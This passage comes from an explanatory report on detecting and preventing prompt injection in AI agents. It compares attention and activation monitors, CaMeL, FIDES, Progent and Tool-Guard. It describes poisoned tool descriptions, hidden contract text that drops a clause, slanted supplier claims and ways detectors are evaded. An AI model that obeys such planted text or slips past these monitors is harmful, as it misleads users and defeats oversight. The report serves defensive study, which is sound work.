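α(*s*, *t*) = *w*(*s*, *t*) / [*w*(*u*, *t*) + *w*(*c*, *t*)],

where *s* is an uncalled tool, *u* the user's query and *c* the called tool. MindGuard raises an alarm if α exceeds a threshold τ for either part of the call, and names *s* as the source.

Squaring the weights stops a long description from scoring high just because it is long. A hundred tokens with a weight of 0.001 each add up to 0.1, the same as one token with a weight of 0.1. After squaring, the single token counts a hundred times as much as the hundred together.

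Invented totals for the email address can illustrate the ratio in the experiment where the description of a tool for adding numbers made Cursor send an email to the attacker. In a normal call, the address might draw 0.50 from the query, 0.30 from the email tool and 0.04 from the adding tool, which gives a ratio of 0.04/0.80 = 0.05. In the poisoned call, the totals might be 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45, which gives 0.45/0.45 = 1. The ratio for the email tool's name could stay low in both calls because the user did want an email, so it helps that MindGuard examines the arguments separately.

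The ratio is based on the rule that only the query and the called tool's own description should influence a call. This is strict, because honest descriptions sometimes refer to other tools. The bank-transfer tool's description, for example, requires an identity check first. MindGuard also records the attention that earlier results receive, but only tool descriptions can trigger its alarm, so it would miss the officer's planted memory.

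### How well MindGuard works

Wang and colleagues tested five open models of at most 14 billion parameters, two of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of seven settings. The attacks came from MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned tools that the agent doesn't call. The table gives the average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch progressively more attacks. The last column gives the approximate score of a random ranking in the harder test, calculated from the number of calls of each kind.

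| Model | Reasoning | Against calls with clean descriptions | Against calls that ignored a poisoned description | Random ranking in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | off | 99.4% | 93.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8b | on | 99.2% | 98.1% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14b | off | 97.0% | 87.1% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14b | on | 97.9% | 92.9% | 37% |
| Phi-4 | on | 98.2% | 96.8% | 77% |
| Mistral-7b | off | 94.4% | 81.6% | 13% |
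| Gemma2-9b | off | 99.2% | 94.7% | 18% |

The paper's headline figure of 94% to 99% comes from the easier test. The harmless calls in that test came from ToolACE, a separate dataset without poisoned descriptions, so they also differed from the attacks in their tools and requests. In the harder test, the harmless calls also had a poisoned description in their context, but the model had ignored it. A detector that only recognised planted text would fail this test, so MindGuard's results are good evidence that it detects something related to influence.

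An operator also has to choose a threshold. For Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, a threshold of 0.9 caught 87.4% of the poisoned calls and raised false alarms on 0.4% of the clean ones. If one call in a hundred were poisoned, about 69% of alarms would be correct. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool at least 95.5% of the time, and it added less than 5% to the running time.

Wang and colleagues also compared MindGuard with four other defences, including MELON, and report that it outperformed them all. They give the results only in graphs, and for the comparison they had to adapt methods built for other attacks.

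The evaluation is weakest against attackers who know about the detector and could look for wording that changes the call while drawing little attention. Wang and colleagues argue that this is hard because a text must receive attention somewhere in the model to change its decision, but they did not run an automated search for such wording. They offer two subtle descriptions as support. One, with a ratio of 0.51, made the agent delete an email that the user wanted marked as read. The other, with a ratio of 0.38, shifted the destination of a driving route.

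The paper counts both as detectable because they scored higher than clean calls. But a threshold of 0.9 or 0.7 would have missed both. Catching them would take a threshold near 0.3. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate for the same model was 8.2% on clean calls and 30.0% on calls where the agent had ignored a poisoned description.

### A perfect ranking that missed 69% of attacks

*Attention Tracker* (2024) reports a "distraction effect" in which certain attention heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one during a prompt injection. Its detector measures how much attention these heads give the original instruction just before the model starts to answer, and raises an alarm if the amount is too low.

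*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested Attention Tracker on two benchmarks. The detector had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on both. AUROC, also called AUC, is the probability that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless text, so guessing would give 0.5. Every attack therefore looked more suspicious than every harmless text, but the detector still missed 69% of the attacks on the benchmark built from exam questions, because their scores fell on the harmless side of the preset threshold. An operator needs labelled examples from its own application to set the threshold correctly.

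The researchers then searched automatically for wording that would get past the detector and still make the model obey. Attention Tracker missed between 66% and 96% of these attacks on one benchmark and all of them on the other. This was a small test on a very small model, with full access to the model's internals. Wang and colleagues expect attackers to lack that access when a company keeps its model closed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that an attention tracker Google tested on Gemini, set to a strict threshold, caught some attacks from one search method but struggled with those from another.

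Agents pose a further problem because they read long tool results. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran Attention Tracker with five small models on tasks from AgentDojo. Its AUROC averaged 0.57, compared with 0.97 on short texts. They also trained a new classifier on all the attention heads, which reached 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo data but at most 0.65 when trained on other data. The AgentDojo set had only 51 examples, so these figures are rough.

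### Does attention show the cause?

Attention weights show where a model took information from, but not what it did with it. A model may give a planted instruction a lot of attention and then refuse it. Influence can also be indirect. If the agent repeats a planted rule in its written reasoning, its next call can draw on that reasoning instead of the description that contained the rule.

Kawasaki and Lee found that an attack does not always draw attention away from the user's instruction. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads gave the instruction more attention when an AgentDojo text contained an attack. Attention Tracker relies on attacks reducing this attention and discards these heads.

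Wang and colleagues cite two 2019 papers that disagree about whether attention explains a model's output, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*. They cite the first for its finding that one can manipulate a single attention head without changing the output. They answer that MindGuard adds up attention across many heads and layers, which should be harder to manipulate, but they concede that attention "is not strictly causal". They also prove that if a tool call passes MindGuard's check, every uncalled tool's influence on it is below a certain limit. However, the proof defines influence as the attention total itself, so it can't show that an uncalled tool's description left the agent's decision unchanged.

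A counterfactual test could show whether the attention ratio for a given call predicted how much the call's probability changes when the planted text is removed. The evaluation of MindGuard instead compares attention with the outcomes of attacks. An activation or attention monitor records far more of a run than the log does, but it still covers only one run, so it can estimate influence only from patterns that accompanied influence in earlier runs.

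### Reading the model's internal state

Other detectors read the model's activations instead of its attention weights. *Get my drift?* (2024) introduced an early method for agents' outside text. It records the activations at the last token twice, once with only the user's task and once with the outside text added, and subtracts:

Δ = activations(task and text) − activations(task).

A simple classifier then learns to predict, from the difference a text causes, whether that text is clean or contains a planted task. The idea is that a planted task moves the model away from the user's task.

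The largest test on agents so far is by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes on eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. Each probe uses a weighted sum of the activations just before the model begins its next message to estimate whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On AgentDojo tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training, the probes had AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979. These scores are slightly optimistic because the researchers report the layer that did best in this same test.

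The probes can also trigger a defence. When a probe raised an alarm, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. This cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks.

High scores can mislead, however, if the attacks in a test differ from the harmless examples in some irrelevant way. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to detect malicious banners on screenshots of web pages, and it reached an AUC of 0.998. When they replaced the words on the banners with gibberish, the probe still distinguished these pages from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998, but it could not distinguish gibberish from real attacks. It may have learned to detect banners whose text looks a certain way. For attacks hidden in a page's code or a tool's result, a classifier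 given only four simple facts, such as how much the attack lengthened the prompt, perfectly separated attacks from harmless examples.

That study used one model and 20 test runs. Dong and colleagues respond that such shortcuts matter less with more training data. In their experiments, the gap between training and test scores narrowed as they added examples. This makes memorising less likely, but it doesn't rule out reliance on a cue that all planted instructions share, such as sounding like orders.

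### Detecting an attack that failed

The probes of Dong and colleagues learn to detect whether an injection is present, not whether it influenced the agent. The researchers examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had raised an alarm. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that in 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not act to defend itself.

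Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on 2,000 attacks per model, separating attacks the model obeyed from those it resisted. The signals were Attention Tracker, the probe from Dong and colleagues, and three others that they adapted. PIShield is a probe trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones. The J-lens, a tool from Anthropic, translates activations into words, which they searched for concepts related to attacks. The role probe, based on the work of Ye and colleagues, measures how far the model represents outside text as if it were a system prompt. The table gives each signal's AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

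| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B, attack succeeded | Qwen3.6-35B, attack failed | Gemma 4 26B, attack succeeded | Gemma 4 26B, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

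PIShield and the J-lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong signal and is also easy for the model to reject. This is a weakness for users, because the successful attacks do the harm. Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks, perhaps because it measures how much the user's instruction still influences the model when it starts to answer. But the successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and type, which may explain part of the gap. The prompts were short and clearly labelled the outside text, so Attention Tracker's good result here doesn't contradict its poor one on AgentDojo.

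A detector can also learn to predict whether an injection will succeed. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained two probes on attention weights, one to detect whether an injection is present and one to predict whether the model will follow it. In Qwen3-8B, the first relied on about 10 attention heads and the second on 100 to 300, mostly different ones. In a sentiment classification test using the plainest instructions, 322 of 500 attacks failed anyway. A detector of presence alone blocked all 322. The two probes together blocked 12.4% of these failed attacks, and they missed successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of all attacks.

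Unlike most defences that check tool calls, this one covers tasks where the model only writes, including summaries. But the second probe was trained on cases where fixed rules could show that the model had followed an injected instruction. Such rules would probably not detect a summary that leaves out clause 14 of the officer's contract.

### Users of closed models

The officer's company can't use any of these detectors if its provider doesn't share the model's attention and activations. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes this limitation for MindGuard, which Wang and colleagues intend mainly for providers. Even for a provider, recording attention can take a lot of memory. Kawasaki and Lee found that one standard method raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, although they think a version that uses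 less memory is possible.

Dong and colleagues propose probing a substitute model. They gave Qwen3-8B the records of other models' runs, and its probe detected injections about as well as the other models' own probes did. A company could therefore use a small open model to check a closed model's inputs for injections. This works because whether an injection is present depends only on the text. Influence also depends on the model making the decision, so the substitute effectively monitors inputs, and its activations can't directly show what swayed a different model.

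A detector outside the model can also examine the content of tool calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes one that an operator can install between the agent and its tools. By the paper's own account, this detector offers less detail than MindGuard on attacks that don't alter observable behaviour, which are the reason to look inside the model.

### Slanted text with no instruction in it

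All these evaluations used attacks that tell the model to do something, which a page that praises Relecloud or presents a figure in a flattering way doesn't do. The closest evidence comes from WAInjectBench, a set of tests for detectors that protect web agents. Gupta and Tembey report its finding that existing detectors do substantially worse on attacks without explicit instructions or visible changes to the page. That result is about detectors in general, so it doesn't show how well a probe would recognise a slanted product description.

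Reading the influence from inside the model may be difficult. To find out what their probes had learned, Dong and colleagues compared the probes' scores with the models' answers to 128 statements about the context. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was the statement that a tool's output contains a directive about how to respond. For several other models, the best match was about the risk of following injected instructions. Promotional text that gives no directive may not change the scores of such probes.

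MindGuard might do better with the uncalled currency converter, whose false claim about payments might receive unusual attention when the agent opens the account with Relecloud. MindGuard's ratio doesn't depend on whether the text is a claim or an instruction. Web pages are harder, because an agent comparing suppliers has to draw heavily on them, so strong attention to a page is normal.

A probe for slanted text would need different training examples. Researchers could have an agent make the same choices with and without a sales sentence, as in the shopping experiments, and train the probe to predict how far the sentence shifts the choice. If this worked, a provider could estimate influence from a single run. But the probe, like a replay, would not show whether a stated price was true.

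## Can it be prevented by limiting what the agent reads when it decides?

Text cannot influence a decision if the agent makes that decision without the text in its context. If the officer's assistant picks a supplier without its stored memories in the context, the planted line about Relecloud has no effect, and nobody has to detect it. This is difficult because an agent needs most of what it reads for some part of its task.

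In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent in two, so that one model reads outside text and another decides what to do. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this "Dual LLM" pattern underlies CaMeL and FIDES, two of the best-known defences against prompt injection.

### CaMeL: a planner that never reads the pages

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe the system's parts. In the officer's case they would work as follows:

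1. A planner, which is a language model, receives the officer's request but no web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might look up each supplier's price and certificates, pick the cheapest supplier that qualifies and open an account there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from a page, a second model reads the page and returns the answer in a fixed format. This quarantined model cannot call tools.
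4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with the people who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written for that tool checks the labels. The rule for email might refuse an address that came from a web page.

A planted command to email the company's requirements to a stranger fails here because the planner never reads the command, and the model that does read it cannot send email.

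A false claim about Relecloud's certificate gets much further, because the quarantined model reads it and answers "yes", and the program carries on as planned. Tallam and Miller write that CaMeL, by default, rejects any call whose arguments derive from untrusted data. The supplier's name derives from such data, so the officer would have to approve the account or relax the rule for opening accounts. If the officer relaxes the rule, the false claim determines who gets the account.

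CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, which seems a small loss for stopping every attack it was designed to stop. (Tallam and Miller give 67%, probably from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.) Narisetty and colleagues report that it also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's results also depend on the model, and were much poorer with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planner has to write a correct program for data it has never seen, which is harder than deciding one step at a time, and a weaker model makes more mistakes. Someone also has to write and maintain a rule for every tool, and Tallam and Miller expect these rules to become inconsistent in companies with hundreds of tools.

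### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES keeps the agent's usual step-by-step loop but labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything the agent derives from several pieces is trusted only if all of them are. A typical policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the agent chose it in a trusted context.

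With labels alone, most agents could do little useful work, because reading a single web page makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The planner receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs information about the contents, it can query an isolated model.

With these policies, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 152 against an undefended agent. Without the policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planner could still read the contents of variables. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

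| Area | No defence | Labels and policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables restores much of the performance lost to the labels, except on travel tasks, where the policies already permitted most actions and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Microsoft now offers FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

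FIDES can also limit the isolated model's answers, for example to yes or no, or to one item from a list. A policy can then let the planner act on the answer even though it came from untrusted text, because one bit of information is too little to contain a command.

However, a choice among *n* options takes only log₂ *n* bits, so one bit is enough to choose between two suppliers and three bits are enough to choose among eight. If FIDES lets through only the information the decision requires, whoever wrote the page can still determine the decision, though they can't make the agent do anything else. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them, so their results don't show how restricting answers affects steered choices.

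Summaries have a similar weakness. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The planner never reads the emails, so the action is safe, but one of the emails can still make the isolated model write an empty summary. The white type in Relecloud's contract could make a summary omit clause 14 in the same way. A stricter policy could require the message to be trusted, but that would forbid sending any summary of an untrusted email.

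The labels also have to be right. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. If the officer's assistant loads its memories without a label, FIDES treats the planted line as trusted, just like the officer's own words.

### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read anything but restricts its tool calls. A language model writes rules based on the user's request, such as one that allows Slack messages only to a certain person. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

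Agents often learn partway through a task that they need another tool, so the rules have to change. This is risky, since the model that proposes changes reads the results of tool calls, which may contain planted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such text may lead Progent to loosen its rules. Progent's answer is to compare the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, then new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when

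*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that they allow nothing the old ones forbade. Any other change requires approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically granted every request for approval. The initial rules without updates reduced it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval. In the small reproduction by Narisetty and colleagues, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the agent completed fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

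Progent does not cover attacks that make an agent favour one valid option over another, and its update rule might help such an attack succeed. Suppose the officer's request allows an account with any of five suppliers, but a web page misleads the model that writes the rules into treating only Relecloud as qualified. The model removes the other four from the list. Because the new rules allow fewer calls, they take effect without approval, and the agent can choose only Relecloud. This attack is hypothetical, but it shows that removing permissions is safe only when the danger is an unwanted extra action.

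### The planner still reads the tool descriptions

None of these three designs protects the planner from a poisoned tool description, a gap Wang and colleagues pointed out in CaMeL. A planner needs information about which tools exist and what they do, and Costa and colleagues state that they trust tool descriptions. The model that writes Progent's initial rules receives the list of tools together with the request. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) demonstrated attacks that manipulate planning in existing agent systems through tool descriptions.

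Shi and colleagues introduced Tool-Guard in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In the same paper, they measured how well five earlier defences handle poisoned descriptions of tools that the agent need not call. They ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and poisoned about 40% of the tools. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES. The table gives their results in percent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
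|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3 → 19.6 | 80.4 → 76.3 |
| Removing tools that the task doesn't need | 42.3 → 10.3 | 78.4 → 69.1 |
| Repeating the user's request after each call | 39.2 → 43.3 | 76.3 → 85.6 |
| DRIFT, which also generates rules for calls | 20.6 → 24.7 | 76.3 → 68.0 |
| Progent | 32.0 → 19.6 | 73.2 → 43.3 |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3 → 2.1 | 76.3 → 72.2 |

The success rates without a defence differ partly because the researchers wrote special descriptions for Progent and DRIFT to mislead the models that generate their rules. Progent still stopped some attacks, but far fewer than its 1.0% attack success rate on web pages and emails would suggest.

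Tool-Guard uses what Shi and colleagues call isolated planning. Recall the experiment with Cursor, in which the description of a tool for adding numbers made the agent send an email to the attacker's address. Tool-Guard would deal with it in four steps:

1. The planner reads all the descriptions and proposes an email to the attacker.
2. A language model makes two checks before the call runs. One is whether the tool suits the user's task. The other is whether the arguments come from the user's request or from earlier results. The address comes from neither, so the call fails.
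3. Tool-Guard moves the email tool into a separate group. The email tool isn't malicious, but another description seems to be influencing how the agent uses it.
4. The planner tries again, once with each group of descriptions. When it reads only the email tool's description, the attacker's instruction is gone, and it can use the address the user gave.

Shi and colleagues also tested the checks without the separate groups. Just as few attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 26.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 58.8% with the full system. The separate groups therefore help the agent finish its work after the checks stop an attack.

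This is a problem for steered choices, because the checks examine only actions. In the example of the currency converter with the false claim about payments, the agent proposes a trial account with Relecloud. The account suits the task and Relecloud's name appears in earlier search results, so the proposal passes both checks. Tool-Guard starts isolating tools only after a suspicious call, so the converter's description stays in the context and determines the agent's choice.

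The 2.1% may also be optimistic for more conspicuous attacks. In the second check, the model is told to flag accounts and addresses that look like an attacker's, and those in the paper's examples contain words that make them easy to spot. A real attacker would pick an ordinary-looking account. The paper also describes its method inconsistently. The algorithm queries the planner separately for each group of tools, but the paper's planning prompt contains both groups and only forbids mixing them. If the experiments used that prompt, the planner was still reading the poisoned descriptions.

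Tool-Guard is fairly cheap in tokens, using about 1.45 times as many as an undefended agent, but tasks took about 3.7 times as long.

Removing unneeded tools is a cruder method, but it suits the converter better because the converter's description never enters the context. It reduced attacks to 10.3% in the table, but it also lowered task completion by about nine percentage points. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter version, which turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate listing the permitted kinds of action. The server hides every tool the certificate doesn't cover. If someone asks for a summary of recent records, for example, the agent never sees the tool for exporting them. In tests with real models, no unsafe action ran, but the system still accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts for review. A stricter setting removed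 those too but made the system substantially less useful.

Hiding tools doesn't help if the task needs them, and the officer may well want prices converted from euros. But the assistant doesn't need the converter's description while it chooses a supplier. A developer could have it gather and convert the prices first, then choose in a separate model call that contains the officer's request and the collected facts, but no tool descriptions or memories. This would keep the converter's false claim and the planted line from influencing the decision, unless they had already affected which facts the assistant collected. It would also remove useful memories, such as the company's bad experience with a supplier last year.

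### Checking the text before the agent reads it

A company can also have someone review a tool's description before any agent uses it. A careful reviewer would probably ask why a currency converter's description mentions suppliers. But a server can change the text after it is approved, in the "rug pull" that Invariant Labs described. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026) points out that MCP has no standard mechanism to guarantee that the model reads the text a person approved.

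Pinning closes this gap. The host stores the approved description, or a digital fingerprint of it, and refuses to load a different one until someone has reviewed the change. Understanding Data's *Tool poisoning* advises developers to treat a changed description like changed code. COBRA includes such a check. However, someone must do a new review whenever a supplier updates its tools, and the agent may lose a tool while the review is pending.

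A digital signature would show who published a description and that nobody has altered it since. This helps if an attacker tampers with an honest company's tool, but not if a publisher signs a false or boastful description of its own. Pinning doesn't help either if the first version was already slanted.

Automatic scanners are cheaper than human reviewers and can check web pages and emails, which nobody can review in advance. But there is evidence that they often react to how an attack looks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, examined both separate filters and models trained to resist injection. When given two harmless questions in one prompt, one trained version of Llama 3 refused the second in 90% of cases on a general knowledge test, compared with 4% before the training, apparently because planted commands in its training data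 tended to come last. Adding a single word common in attacks to a harmless prompt raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%.

These experiments measured how much harmless text the defences rejected, but not how much persuasive text they let through. A detector that relies on the typical words and position of a command has little to detect when a page only praises a product. *TRUSTDESC* (2026), by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, separates tool descriptions that contain malicious instructions from those that contain only misleading claims. It reports that existing defences, which mainly look for unusual instructions, are ineffective against misleading claims. The self-praise that worked so well in the experiments on tool choice contains no instructions either. The paper proposes generating trusted descriptions instead of relying on the ones that tool makers supply.

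Scanners are also unreliable at their intended job. Shi, He and colleagues tested three injection detectors on AgentDojo, and all three had high rates of both false alarms and misses.

### When the pages have to count

Costa and colleagues distinguish data-independent tasks from data-dependent ones, which explains how far these methods can go. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data was. Forwarding three emails to a colleague qualifies if the planner can pass them along unread, but creating a calendar entry only if one of them requests a meeting does not. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent.

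When an assistant chooses a supplier by reading about suppliers, the pages it reads must be able to change its choice, or the officer would have no reason to let it read them. A page that can change the choice with a true price can also change it with a false one. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks in which an agent must act on untrusted content "the deepest open problem here".

Hiding too much can also make decisions worse. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues) argues that rigid protection cuts off the feedback an agent needs to adapt its plan, and proposes verifying actions before the agent commits to them. In one FIDES test, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious because the amount was high, and changed the password without reading the subject line, which FIDES had hidden. The benchmark counted this as a success, but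 the subject line might have shown that the payment was innocent and the change unnecessary.

An agent can still let pages influence its decision in a limited way. It might apply criteria that the officer fixed in advance, reduce each page to a few facts, consult independent sources or ask the officer to approve the result. The agent can combine these methods, but each has a drawback.

**Fixed criteria.** Telling a model which criteria to use isn't enough, as the experiments with passing remarks and with shopping agents showed. It is safer to have ordinary software apply the criteria. Suppose the officer decides beforehand to score each supplier from 0 to 1 on price, reliability and certification, and to combine the scores as

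0.5 × price + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × certification.

Praise now has no effect, because the formula doesn't include it, and a false score can add at most its own weight to the total. Suppose Relecloud deserves scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, for a total of 0.38, and its rival has a total of 0.74. A false certificate alone raises Relecloud to 0.58, and a false price that earns a perfect score alone raises it to 0.68. It needs both lies to win, with 0.88. If the suppliers were nearly equal, one small lie would be enough. The officer also has to know in advance what matters, because the formula leaves out everything else, even a page reporting that Relecloud is about to go bankrupt.

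A quarantined model can extract the numbers the formula needs from the pages and enter them in the fields of a form. This works best for facts that a person could check, such as a price. If a field asks for a judgement, such as the quality of support, slanted wording can still affect the answer. Fields also help with omissions. If a form for reading contracts includes the cost of leaving early, text hidden in Relecloud's contract can no longer make the model skip the subject silently, because the model has to enter either an amount or "none". A false "none" can be checked against clause 14. CaMeL and FIDES provide the tools to build such forms, but their published results measure completed tasks and successful attacks, not how accurately the quarantined model fills in a form when a page is written to mislead it. This approach also requires extra model calls and loses anything the form's designer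 did not anticipate.

**Independent sources.** If three sources report a price and the program takes the middle value, one false price can't move the result outside the range of the other two. With honest prices of $100 and $104, a false price of $60 gives a result of $100. None of the defences in this section includes such a rule, so their results don't show whether it works. The rule fails if the sources aren't independent. Websites copy from each other, and one person can run several of them. Some facts, such as Relecloud's own prices, may have only one original source. Each additional source also takes time to find and read.

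**Human approval.** People stopped every attack that Progent's automatic rules had missed, but they were looking for permissions that the task didn't require. The officer would see a request to open a trial account with Relecloud, which is what a successful comparison should produce. To be useful, the request would have to show which facts decided the choice, where each came from and which supplier would have won without them. The officer could then ask Relecloud for its certificate before signing anything. That takes effort, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who must confirm too many actions get tired of checking them. A company might therefore require approval for decisions like a multi-year contract and let the assistant make small purchases, such as headphones, without it.
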